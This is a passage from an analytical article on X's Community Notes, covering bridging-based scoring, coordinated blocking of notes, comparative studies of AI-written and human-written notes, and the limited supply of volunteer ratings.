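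That second weakness arises because the original model gives each rater a single viewpoint number. Wojcik and colleagues used only one because adding a second reduced the prediction error on held-back ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Their data came from a few thousand Americans in 2021. With a single number, two people who agree about taxes but disagree about a foreign war can appear to have similar viewpoints. If they then disagree about a note on the war, the model cannot attribute the disagreement to viewpoint and may score the note as poor. The model can also make the opposite error, treating partisan approval as broad agreement, if only one side of the war debate rates the note and that side includes people from both ends of the tax debate.

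### Blocking a note on purpose

Honest disagreement can hide a note, but so can a surprisingly small group of people who coordinate dishonest ratings. In the earlier toy example, a note that 95% of both camps approve scores 0.45. If people join camp B and mark the note unhelpful whatever it contains, the score drops below 0.40 and the note is hidden once they make up about 11% of camp B's raters, or just over 5% of all the note's raters.

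The rule does little to stop conspirators from blocking a good note, but it makes publishing a bad one much harder. Suppose that everyone in camp A likes a false note and only 10% of the honest raters in camp B do. The conspirators would have to supply 78% of camp B's ratings to lift its approval to 80%. They would also need a history of rating like members of camp B, or the model would not place them there.

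Most of the known cases involve raters blocking notes. The Telegram campaign against the note on Jacqueline Kennedy, which CJR described, only had to make a shown note undecided again. In 2024 Indicator reported a case that the fact-checking company Logically Facts had found in India. A misleading post accused Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Congress party, of calling all Hindus violent. Nine days later it still had no visible correction, because some raters maintained that it didn't need one. Indicator saw a "juicy incentive" for partisans to gang up on notes in this way. Its *AI Community Notes tracker* links to its later investigation of a "pro-Conservative influence operation" on the programme, so the concern is no longer only theoretical. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study by Truong and colleagues (2025) as evidence that manipulation and rater bias could both distort the results.

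The filter on raters was supposed to help with this, but the 2022 version can miss people who block good notes. A rater's record includes only notes with a provisional verdict of helpful or not helpful. If someone helps to block a good note, the note stays undecided and the bad rating never enters the record. A partisan could earn an excellent record on cryptocurrency scams and miracle cures, where nearly everyone agrees, then vote down every correction of a favourite politician, hurting that record only when the blocking fails.

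Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) would change how much each rater counts. They observe in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has allowed for ideology, every remaining rater has equal influence on the estimate of a note's quality, whether careful or careless. Their alternative is meant to reach reliable scores with fewer ratings and to be harder to manipulate. However, it has a political drawback if it gives some contributors more weight than others. People accept a crowd's verdict partly because no one in the crowd is in charge, and a system becomes more like the expert panels it was supposed to replace as it relies more on its best raters.

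### Coverage against acceptance

The people who built the rule knew that it would leave good notes unpublished. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of them recalls that COVID-19 was a useful test case during the design because it was polarising, and they wanted notes on it that even people who usually disagree would find helpful. They accept fewer notes so that both sides will believe the ones that are shown. A correction that half the audience dismisses as partisan may achieve little, and a few of these could discredit all the others.

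In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues tested this trade-off by surveying 7,387 Twitter users outside the programme. Some saw a misleading post alone, and others saw the same post with a note. Those who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Republicans found the bridging method's notes more helpful than the alternatives by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three.

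These numbers somewhat overstate the chosen algorithm's performance, because the team used the December survey to choose among competing algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison has usually benefited from chance. In April 2022 they surveyed another 15,935 people, using 46 new notes, and the reduction was 26%. That survey included only notes that the new algorithm had scored highly, so the team could not repeat the comparison with the old rule. The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which is the best evidence in favor of the trade-off. Opinions of the notes differed more, with nearly 80% of Democrats finding them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

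A majority vote would publish more notes, including many of the hidden Los Angeles corrections if enough sensible people voted, but the result would depend on who voted. On a post that circulates mainly among one party's supporters, that party would decide, and the eight notes defending the rumour might have won majorities. The bridging rule doesn't decide by majority, which is a large advantage on a platform where people mostly see posts from accounts they already like.

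When an expert panel decides, no bloc of raters can stop a label. DiResta recalls that in 2020 Twitter would have checked a claim about a suspicious batch of ballots against the official count and labelled it if it was false. She thinks the Los Angeles posts would probably have been labelled under that system. But she concedes that many people dismissed the labels, and Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. The studies that Wojcik and colleagues review do not clearly show whether experts or laypeople are more accurate. In one, small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted the majority verdict of fact-checkers. In another, professionals outperformed even well-informed crowds. A third found that a large enough panel of informed laypeople could outperform three expert journalists.

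The case for requiring agreement between the two sides rests on both accepting the notes, so it is strongest on topics where they will. DiResta, who supports the programme, finds that it works very well on scams, AI-generated images and out-of-context videos, which aren't tied to a political side. On these topics, the requirement screens out many bad notes and blocks few good ones. On a stolen-election rumour, it can block every correction, because one side's raters will not approve any, however well worded.

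The December survey also provides some evidence against the defenders' view. Its 38 notes came from eight ranking methods, and people who saw any of them, including notes the bridging method had not picked, were on average 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post. A note can evidently change some people's minds without winning approval from both camps. Nobody in the survey was reading about a ballot count that their own party's leaders were calling fraudulent, and the effect might have been much smaller if they had been. But the millions of people who saw the Los Angeles posts were not all committed partisans, and X withheld the correction from all of them because a much smaller group of raters could not agree on it.

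## How AI-written notes fare with human raters

Human and AI notes go through the same rating process and bridging algorithm, so anyone with X's public data can compare them. Two research teams did so in 2026 and got opposite results.

Li and Bakker, both at MIT, ran their AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the notes. The program submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones.

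*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covers the whole programme from September 2025 to late March 2026. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes and people wrote about 392,000. X showed AI notes at twice the rate of human notes.

| | One AI writer and people, same posts | All AI writers and people, all posts |
|---|---|---|
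| AI notes shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| AI notes rejected | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Human notes rejected | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Most of the reversal comes from the human figures. Human notes did twice as well on the posts in Li and Bakker's study as across the whole programme. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so people were seeing and doubting every post in that study. The human notes in the larger study also cover posts in other languages, posts that hardly anyone saw, and many cryptocurrency scams. Li and Bakker's AI writer did poorly compared with the people who wrote on the same posts, but its 13.1% was still better than the record of 84.7% of human writers.

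The R Street Institute's comparison therefore partly reflects which posts the AI writers received. Li and Bakker avoid this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but their AI notes had a different disadvantage.

### Late notes get fewer ratings

The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post before writing a note, but people did not. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. With the extra exposure, human notes received a median of 51 ratings across the study, compared with 22 for AI notes.

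This matters even if raters like both notes equally, because the scoring penalizes notes with few ratings. As in the earlier example, the formula adds two imaginary raters. If 92% of the real raters in each camp approve of a note with 51 ratings, it scores (51 × 0.92 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 53 − 0.5, or 0.404, and X shows it. With 22 ratings, it scores 0.385 and stays hidden.

Li and Bakker tried several ways to correct for this. Among notes with at least ten ratings, X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes (18.7%) than of the human notes (20.9%). Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the AI share was slightly higher, at 27.9% against 27.0%, but chance could easily explain that difference. When an AI note and a human note on the same post appeared within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Only 190 AI notes met that condition, so the test could easily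 miss a real difference of a few points in either direction.

Li and Bakker's main correction keeps only the ratings of people who rated every note on a post, so that the same people judge the AI and human notes. They then reran X's scoring algorithm on those ratings. The AI notes had an average score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. Very few notes of either kind reached the 0.40 needed for display, because the restriction left only about eight ratings per note. The rerun would have shown 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes, too small a difference to show which kind does better.

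The advantage was also small when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were identical in 71.0% of cases, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

When AI and human notes on the same posts had similar exposure, they were about equally likely to be displayed. AI notes were less likely to be rejected, and this held under every correction, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

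Raters in all of these comparisons could see which notes were AI-written, because X labels them on the rating form. Their ratings may therefore reflect their feelings about AI as well as the quality of the notes. Someone who has read one note on a post also knows more when reading the next, and the public data do not show the order in which raters read them.

### A smaller advantage on the right

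The algorithm assigns each rater a viewpoint number that closely tracks left-right politics on X, with negative values on the left. Li and Bakker used this number to sort raters into three groups and averaged the share of helpful ratings per note.

| Raters | Helpful ratings, AI notes | Helpful ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

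AI notes did better than human notes in all three groups, but their advantage among right-leaning raters was about half as large as in the other two. Left- and right-leaning raters differed by more than six percentage points on the AI notes, compared with less than one on the human notes.

A regression, which also allows for how generous each rater usually is, makes the difference starker. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. For a rater with viewpoint *f*, the estimated advantage of an AI note is:

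0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

An AI note scores about 0.10 higher than a human note both at the centre, where *f* is 0, and on the left, at −0.5. That difference is equivalent to one rater in ten switching from "not helpful" to "helpful". On the right, at +0.5, the advantage is 0.01, and beyond about +0.55 human notes score higher under the formula. The ends of a fitted curve like this are unreliable, but a version that uses the three groups gives similar advantages of 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right.

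Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is true of the simple averages, but the advantage on the right nearly vanishes after adjusting for how generous or strict each rater is. The bridging algorithm requires approval from both sides, so extra approval from the left and centre is of limited help to a note. This may help explain why X did not show more of the AI notes despite their better average ratings.

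The choice of sources is one possible cause. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for human writers, who were far more likely to cite posts on X. Republicans who distrust fact-checkers may also distrust these outlets, but Li and Bakker's analysis of sources did not separate the reactions of left and right.

### Success among decided notes

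Most notes never get a verdict, and the R Street Institute argues that counting them as failures is unfair to their writers. It therefore calculated success rates using only notes that were either shown or rejected. Of these, 88.8% of AI-written notes were shown (5,673 of 6,391), compared with 68.5% of human-written notes (35,118 of 51,248).

This excludes notes that too few people rated, as intended, but also notes on which raters were deadlocked. The fifty-one hidden corrections of the Los Angeles rumour would not count against their writers. A writer could have a 100% success rate with nearly all of its notes hidden.

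Automatic deletion may have hidden some AI failures from the R Street Institute's count. Miller and colleagues confirm that deletion lowers the Community Writer's rejection rate, but they don't say when it began, and the R Street Institute does not discuss deleted notes. For the true AI success rate to be as low as the human rate of 68.5%, about 1,900 rejections would have to be missing, on top of the 718 in the data. The missing rejections would equal 6% of the AI notes in the study, which is not implausible.

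Li and Bakker's program never read ratings or statuses, so it could not have spotted and deleted failing notes. X showed 211 of its 229 decided notes (92.1%), compared with 240 of the 295 decided human notes on the same posts (81.4%). AI notes can evidently do better than human notes without deletion, but the gap is 11 points instead of 20, and this is a rough estimate because only 18 AI notes were rejected.

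In their June 2026 evaluation, Miller and colleagues addressed this problem by counting deleted notes as failures alongside rejected ones and simulating what would have happened if every writer had used the same deletion model. They also excluded notes with too few ratings to judge. The Community Writer then had the highest share of shown notes and a lower failure rate. This is good evidence that deletion alone does not produce the AI advantage, although it comes from the team that built the Community Writer.

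The human figures include a type of note that X does not display. Contributors can label a post "not misleading" and write a note saying, in effect, that it needs no correction. These notes made up 17.6% of human notes in the R Street Institute's data, and AI writers submitted none. Excluding them raises the share of human notes that X showed from 8.9% to at most 10.9%, still well below the AI writers' 18.0%.

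The effect of human notes labeled "not misleading" on the success rate for decided notes is hard to calculate, but they probably do not explain the whole gap between human and AI notes. To explain all of it, they would have to account for about 72% of all human rejections, and contributors would have had to reject 17% of them, four times the rate for human notes in general. The R Street Institute attributes their absence among AI notes to X's interface, which it believes does not offer the label. But X's developer guide lists "not misleading" as an allowed classification, so the people who build AI writers may have chosen to look only for errors.

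The R Street Institute also applied each writer's success rate to 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and no sign of polarisation, and projected that X would show 6,193 of them (88%) if enough people rated them. This assumes that these notes would do as well as notes that received a verdict, but Li and Bakker's results suggest otherwise. Even among their AI notes with at least 50 ratings, X showed just 29.4%, because most of the rest remained undecided. More ratings would surely help some of the 7,040 notes, but far fewer than 88%.

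Success rates also vary widely between writers. In the R Street Institute's data, the seven most productive AI accounts each succeeded with more than 86% of their decided notes, while two small ones succeeded with only 31.6% and 46.2%. Many human writers had a perfect record on decided notes, but only one person had written more than 1,000 notes. In Mantzarlis's November 2025 ranking, raters found 15% of the leading AI writer's notes helpful, while two people in the top ten had 53 helpful notes out of 102 and 53 out of 69. The best human writers choose which posts to annotate and write far fewer notes, and no AI writer in these studies comes close to the share of their notes that raters find helpful.

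### What raters praise and what they fault

Raters can tick reasons for their verdicts, and their reasons for liking AI notes were largely the same in the two studies. Li and Bakker found that raters praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes on the same posts. The difference for unbiased language was smaller (48.3% against 45.5%). Critical raters were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), and less likely to complain of opinion and speculation. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often.

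The praise for sources has some independent support. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates the reliability of news outlets. On its scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' 3.21. The service had no rating for most of the links in human notes, many of which led to social media. An unrated link can still be a good source, since a post on X can be excellent evidence of what somebody posted there.

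AI notes were longer than human ones and harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade level. They also included more links and less abusive language. But when Li and Bakker controlled for all these features, the AI advantage at the political centre fell only from 0.104 to 0.088, so raters must have been responding mostly to something else.

The advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on AI-generated images and video. Li and Bakker's results suggest that reverse image search or a detector for AI watermarks would help with images and video. These results are a better guide than the R Street Institute's more optimistic view, which is based on AI writers labelling posts as manipulated media nearly three times as often as people did. That figure only measures how often they apply the label.

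Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that the post did not need one. In the R Street Institute's data, half of all "not helpful" ratings of AI notes (50.6%) gave this reason, compared with 42.4% for human notes. About one in six of all the ratings that AI notes received, favourable ones included, contained this complaint. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a writer who gives people less reason to complain about bias will see other complaints take a larger share. But the rejected notes contain many real misjudgements:

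- One note correctly identified where a meme character came from, on a post that was making a joke about pop culture.
- Another stated accurately that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany. The post was about the discussion there, not the person's whereabouts.
- A third gave a precise source for a viral clip that somebody had obviously posted as entertainment.

All three notes were accurate but needless. Li and Bakker had tried to prevent such notes. Their program looked for signs of parody in the poster's profile, checked the top comments to see whether people were laughing, and had instructions to write nothing when in doubt. Raters still complained of needless notes much more often with the program than with human writers.

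The R Street Institute's figures for satire and jokes seem to contradict this, but they are weak evidence of how often AI writers miss a joke. X showed 25.9% of the AI notes in this category and only 6.6% of the human notes. The institute assigned topics by searching for keywords in the notes themselves, so the category usually includes notes that warn readers a post is satire and leaves out notes that correct a joke as if it were serious.

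### From late to early

In the winter of 2025–26, AI notes tended to arrive after human ones. By June 2026, when the Community Writer and another writer both had a note on a post and neither had deleted it, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, according to Miller and colleagues. Its access to the wider, faster feeds made this possible. The Community Writer's notes received 55% of all views of shown notes in June, slightly more than their share of those notes. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to the notes' speed.

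Raters take about as long to decide on AI notes as on human ones. The R Street Institute found that, among notes that got a verdict, the median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. One decided note in ten took nearly two days. These times exclude any delay before the note was submitted.

The change in timing probably explains some of the Community Writer's success in June, when it submitted 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. If late notes suffer because they collect fewer ratings, the Community Writer's head start helps its notes collect more. Miller and colleagues' comparison excludes notes with few ratings, but unlike Li and Bakker's main correction, it does not use the same raters for competing notes.

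### Posts with only one kind of note

AI and human writers often cover different posts. Of every 100 posts with a shown note in June, 42 had only AI proposals, 30 had only human proposals, and 28 had both. Raters approved an AI note on 17 of those 28, sometimes along with a human one, and only a human note on the other 11.

The division between AI and human writers depends partly on subject and format. In Li and Bakker's data, video made up 49.1% of the posts on which only their AI writer proposed a note, and 26.4% of a sample on which only people did. People were more likely to cover plain text. When the AI writer found too little evidence to write a note, people wrote one on 94% of the sports posts and 73% of the posts about AI-generated content, but on only 33% of those about politics. Miller and colleagues similarly find that human notes often do well on fast-moving subjects and on those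 that require nuance.

Miller and colleagues believe the AI note satisfied people on the 42 posts where no human proposed a note. Testing this would require knowing how often people write notes on posts without an AI note.

Li and Bakker's study offers rough evidence that volunteers leave many posts without a note even when users have flagged them as possibly misleading, whether or not an AI has written a good one. Their AI writer usually came late, yet 783 of the 1,597 flagged posts it wrote notes for, or 49%, had no human note. Of the flagged posts where it wrote nothing for lack of evidence, 55% had no human note either, although other AI writers had covered only 11% of them.

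Miller and colleagues' figure covers only posts where some note won approval, so the notes that X showed from Li and Bakker's writer are a closer comparison. About 48% of those were on posts where no human had proposed a note. For all AI writers in June, the share was 71% (42 of 59). The increase fits Miller and colleagues' explanation, because by June contributors could often see an AI note before starting their own. But AI writers were also receiving many posts that fewer people had asked about, and perhaps no volunteer would have written notes on those.

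People may also be writing less for other reasons. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell 8.4% as the programme shrank in 2025. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* quotes research by Renault and colleagues, who noticed a substantial fall in proposed notes after Grok's introduction. They suspected that chatbots were partly replacing notes but had no evidence that this caused the fall. But the R Street Institute found that people kept submitting between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI note-writing grew, so there was no obvious collapse before the spring of 2026.

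To settle the question, X could withhold AI notes from a random sample of posts and count the human notes that appeared there. If people wrote on many more of those posts than usual, AI notes would be replacing human ones, either because volunteers were satisfied with the AI notes or because they had given up competing. A survey of contributors who had viewed the AI notes could help distinguish these two reasons.

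## The limited supply of human ratings

An AI writer can draft notes at any hour, but every rating takes a volunteer's time. The R Street Institute assumes a minute and a half per rating to read the post, judge the note and its sources, and tick reasons. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured delays on 30,791 notes about health. The median delay was 10.4 hours from the post to the first note, and another 7.2 hours from that note to the first verdict. AI drafting can shorten the first delay, but the second depends on volunteers' ratings.

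Most of the health notes (87.9%) never got a verdict, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of ratings. Undecided notes have the status "Needs More Ratings", but this describes only about half of them accurately. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. The other 46% had met that minimum and remained undecided for some other reason, such as disagreement among raters.

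### Seventy-nine ratings per note

In total, ratings are plentiful. The R Street Institute's data, which run from September 2025 to March 2026, list 33.6 million ratings for 424,000 notes, or about 79 per note, nearly eight times the minimum. The two totals may not cover exactly the same notes. The institute downloaded 35.5 million ratings and does not explain why 1.9 million of them are missing from its split between AI and human notes. Some may belong to older notes that people were still rating. Even if all of them belonged to the 424,000 notes, the average would rise only to 84.

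*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate count, using X's data release of 1 October 2026, which holds 235 million ratings on 3.1 million notes. Notes written in 2025 had about 83 ratings each, and notes written in 2026 had about 50. Wack and Warren attribute the drop to the 2026 notes being newer. Age probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because X makes a note's status final after two weeks and most of the 2026 notes were much older than that. The number of notes also grew, from about 67,000 a month in 2025 to 97,000 a month in 2026.

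Even 50 ratings per note is five times the minimum of ten. About 334,000 of the notes in the R Street Institute's data were undecided. If 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings, as in June, bringing each of those notes up to ten would have taken at most 1.8 million ratings, or about 5% of the total. The shortage is therefore mostly due to how ratings are distributed among notes.

Many ratings go to posts that are already attracting attention. Wack and Warren sampled 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Notes that called one of these posts misleading received a median of 56 ratings. The mean was higher, at 186, because a minority of notes drew far more ratings than the rest.

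Many other ratings go to "not misleading" notes, which X cannot show. By Wack and Warren's figures, these notes drew about 12 million ratings in 2025, or 18% of all ratings on that year's notes. Those ratings are not necessarily wasted, since a "not misleading" note may persuade raters to reject a needless correction. Still, giving the neglected notes ten ratings each would have taken less than a sixth as many.

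X cannot simply move surplus ratings to other notes, because contributors choose what to rate and a note in Japanese needs raters who read Japanese. Extra ratings from one camp may also do little for a note that the other camp has not rated.

### Why ten ratings are rarely enough

Ten ratings is a minimum, and most notes need more because of the imaginary raters that the scoring formula in effect adds to each note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the core model currently behaves as if there were about nine of them, many more than the two in the toy examples. A note with *k* real ratings reaches the score of 0.40 only if its average surplus approval is at least:

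0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ *k*)

Surplus approval is the part of a rating that the rater's leniency and viewpoint do not predict. If the model predicts a rating of 0.3 and the rater marks the note helpful, which counts as 1, the surplus is 0.7.

| Real ratings | Average surplus approval needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

A note with ten ratings needs near-unanimous approval from people who are usually hard to please, while a note with a hundred needs little more than the nominal 0.40. Since November 2025, X has relaxed this rule with a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them.

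### Two ways to measure efficiency

The R Street Institute divides the total ratings on each group's notes by the number of those notes that X showed. AI writers received 304 ratings per shown note, and people received 908. The institute concludes that a rating on an AI note was about three times as likely to contribute to a published correction as a rating on a human-written note.

That conclusion does not quite follow. The threefold difference is the product of two smaller ones: X showed AI notes twice as often as human notes, and the average AI note drew 55 ratings, compared with 81 for a human note. This measure makes a note look more efficient when fewer people rate it, but in Li and Bakker's study, the AI notes' main disadvantage was that they arrived late and collected fewer ratings.

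The human figure also includes ratings on the "not misleading" notes. If those notes drew ratings at the rates Wack and Warren report, leaving them out would lower the figure from 908 to between 750 and 810, which is still about two and a half times the AI figure.

Miller and colleagues instead measure the chance that a given rating is for a note that X ends up showing. In June 2026, the chance was 29% for ratings of the Community Writer's notes and 17% for ratings of notes by "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers with the best records.

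To see why the two measures differ, suppose two writers each submit ten notes and have one shown. The first writer's shown note gets 50 ratings and the other nine get 10 each. The second writer covers more popular posts, so each note gets ten times as many ratings.

| | Ratings per shown note | Share of ratings on shown notes |
|---|---|---|
| Writer on obscure posts | 140 | 36% |
| Writer on popular posts | 1,400 | 36% |

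In both cases, a rating is equally likely to go to a note that is shown, although the number of ratings per shown note differs tenfold. The share of ratings on shown notes therefore better reflects what rating is like for a volunteer. In June, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of shown notes, so it used about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as everyone else combined. Its lead over the top human writers in the share of ratings on shown notes was smaller, at less than two to one.

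X can't tell from either measure where another rating would help most. The five-hundredth rating on a popular note counts as productive in the Miller team's figures if X shows the note, though that rating probably changed nothing. A tenth rating on a neglected note could determine whether X shows it.

### The cost of unneeded notes

The R Street Institute counted 277,282 ratings that marked an AI note as unnecessary, which comes to about 6,900 hours of volunteers' time. The institute values that time at $103,500, using a rate of $15 an hour, and compares it with the $577,000 to $3.4 million worth of professional fact-checking labour that AI writers supplied.

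The comparison is generous to the AI writers. The lower figure is what all 31,464 notes they submitted would cost at 20 minutes each and $55.11 an hour, including the 82% that X did not show. Counting only the 5,673 shown notes reduces the range to between $104,000 and $625,000, which is less than the $646,500 the institute estimates for all the time people spent rating AI notes. The claimed saving therefore depends on including the cost of notes that hardly anyone saw. AI notes may still be worthwhile, because a correction that reaches hundreds of thousands of readers may be worth far more than the hours it took to write.

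Human writers also waste raters' time with unneeded notes, perhaps as often as AI writers do. The R Street Institute found the "not needed" complaint in a larger share of unfavourable ratings for AI notes (50.6%) than for human notes. But Wack and Warren point out that since October 2022 the rating form has offered this reason only for notes that call a post misleading. That includes every AI note, but raters could not choose it for the nearly one-fifth of human notes that do not call the post misleading. Among all notes that do, the complaint appeared in 53% to 57% of unfavourable ratings every year from 2023 to 2026. The form may therefore explain the institute's entire gap. However, Li and Bakker found more of these complaints about AI notes than about human notes on the same posts, so the AI writers' weakness with jokes and opinions is probably real.

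### How many neglected notes would succeed

The R Street Institute projects that, with enough ratings, 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected AI notes would be shown, more than doubling the current total of 5,673. The projection would be plausible if raters had passed over the neglected notes by chance.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can write notes on posts that few people see, and that raters can ignore notes they do not find helpful. If people tend to leave mediocre notes unrated, the neglected notes will be worse than the decided ones.

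Raters also seem to avoid hard work. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which notes were proposed between January 2024 and June 2025. They recruited 382 Americans and had two of them judge how believable each post's claim was and how hard it would be to check. Notes were shown on 9.3% of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those judged hardest.

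Difficult posts attracted as many proposed notes as easy ones, but the leading note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each step up the five-point difficulty scale. Most of the missing ratings were helpful ones, and the number of unhelpful ratings did not fall significantly. Because few raters opposed these notes, Wack and colleagues conclude that people were avoiding them. The result is worrying because the claims that were hardest to check were also the most believable. Only 4.6% of posts that scored high on both difficulty and believability had a shown note.

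The study's main weakness is that the two people who judged a post rarely agreed on how hard it was to check. Random error like this usually makes an effect look smaller, so the true difference may be larger. The notes on difficult claims were also slightly weaker, with fewer links and more complaints that they missed key points. A neglected note may therefore be a poor one, or a decent one on a subject that takes effort to check, and notes of either kind are unlikely to reach the 88% success rate in the institute's projection.

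Laprevotte's data allow a better estimate. Of 529,847 undecided notes that met all of the core model's other conditions, he found that 178,783 (34%) had enough surplus approval to be shown if further ratings resembled the ones they already had. Many of them were unlikely to get more ratings. Of those old enough to have a complete record, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

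If the same 34% applied to the institute's 7,040 notes, about 2,400 more would be shown. At the 29.4% success rate of Li and Bakker's most-rated AI notes, about 2,100 more would be shown. Both rates come from other sets of notes, but they suggest that more ratings would raise the number of shown AI notes by about 40%.

X could test this with relatively few ratings. Ten ratings for each of the 7,040 notes would total 70,400, or 0.2% of the ratings in the institute's data. If X sent raters to a random sample of neglected notes, the share of those notes that succeeded would replace all of these estimates.

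### Who does the rating

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 people who write or rate at least one note in a month. About 40,000 of them write notes, so at least 93% only rate. The R Street Institute's data imply roughly five million ratings a month, or about eight per participant. At a minute and a half per rating, that would take each participant about twelve minutes a month.

New writers are less likely to stay than they used to be.

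| First note written | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| January to June 2023 | 46% |
| July to December 2023 | 40% |
| January to June 2024 | 34% |
| July to December 2024 | 31% |

AI writers cannot have caused most of this decline. They arrived in September 2025, so only the last group could have encountered any in its first year, and retention had already fallen by 12 points. The share of notes that raters found helpful had also been falling since May 2024. In October 2025, just a month after AI writers arrived, Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reported signs of fatigue among volunteers.

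It is less clear what happened after AI writers arrived. Indicator argued in early 2026 that AI notes were partly hiding the decline among human contributors. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that the programme's most active users appreciate AI notes and have asked for related features. That is some evidence, but it comes from the company and concerns people who stayed.

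Volunteers seem to have written about as many notes in June as before, although fewer of their notes reached the public. The Community Writer submitted 41% of the notes that month. If June matched the 2026 average of 97,000 notes, everyone else submitted about 57,000. People had written between 54,000 and 70,000 a month the previous winter. The estimate is rough because June may have been busier than average and "everyone else" includes other AI writers.

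That loss of success could discourage them over time. To test how much publication matters to writers, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for being shown with those whose first note scored just below it. Chance largely determines which notes X shows this close to the threshold, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Having the first note shown raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. When all notes briefly disappeared from X by accident in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. People evidently have reasons to take part other than seeing their notes shown, though some may not have noticed that the notes were gone.

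The study follows writers, but the programme is short of raters. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers find it satisfying to rate a note that X later shows, and that this may keep them involved, but give no retention data. The nearest available measure is Wack and Warren's totals, in which notes written in 2025 drew about 5.6 million ratings per month of writing and notes written in 2026 drew about 4.9 million. The supply of ratings may not have fallen, because the most recent notes were still collecting them and automatic deletion may have stopped others from collecting more. But it does not seem to have grown, while the number of notes per month rose by more than 40%.

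### Limiting the drafts

X's most direct protection for raters is its quota, which cuts an AI writer's daily limit when its notes do badly. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, shows what can happen without a quota. From 2019 the project paid outsiders who found security flaws in the program. Language models then made it easy to write long, plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. The project received only about two reports a week, but each occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. It stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

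Curl's reviewers had to examine every report because any of them might have described a real danger, but raters on X have no such duty. When drafts outnumber the people willing to read them, curl's volunteers wear out, while on X the notes go unrated. Overload is therefore harder to see on X, and it affects good and bad notes alike. Someone who sent curl a false report risked almost nothing and might have earned a reward, while an AI writer on X loses part of its quota for a rejected note. But the quota discourages notes that people ignore less than notes they rate badly, because X excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings from one of the two hit rates it uses.

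### Directing raters' attention

The R Street Institute proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with high success rates. It believes X currently ignores a writer's record when it offers notes for rating, but Miller and colleagues report that top writers already get priority in the notifications X sends to contributors.

Extending this priority would probably produce more shown notes per rating, but it would also favour writers who are already ahead. A note with more ratings reaches 0.40 more easily, so writers who get more attention will look better for that reason alone. Newcomers would wait longer for a verdict, in a programme that already struggles to keep them. Writers who take on difficult claims would also be disadvantaged, because raters avoid notes on those claims, which hurts the writers' records.

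X could instead send people to individual notes whose early ratings are strong but too few, regardless of who wrote the notes. Laprevotte's 178,783 notes are obvious candidates. Meta does something similar with its rating feed, which favours notes on recent and fast-spreading posts and may place notes higher when there is more agreement that they are helpful. This directs ratings to where a correction could reach the most people, but it leaves notes on less-viewed posts with even fewer ratings.

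### Making each rating go further

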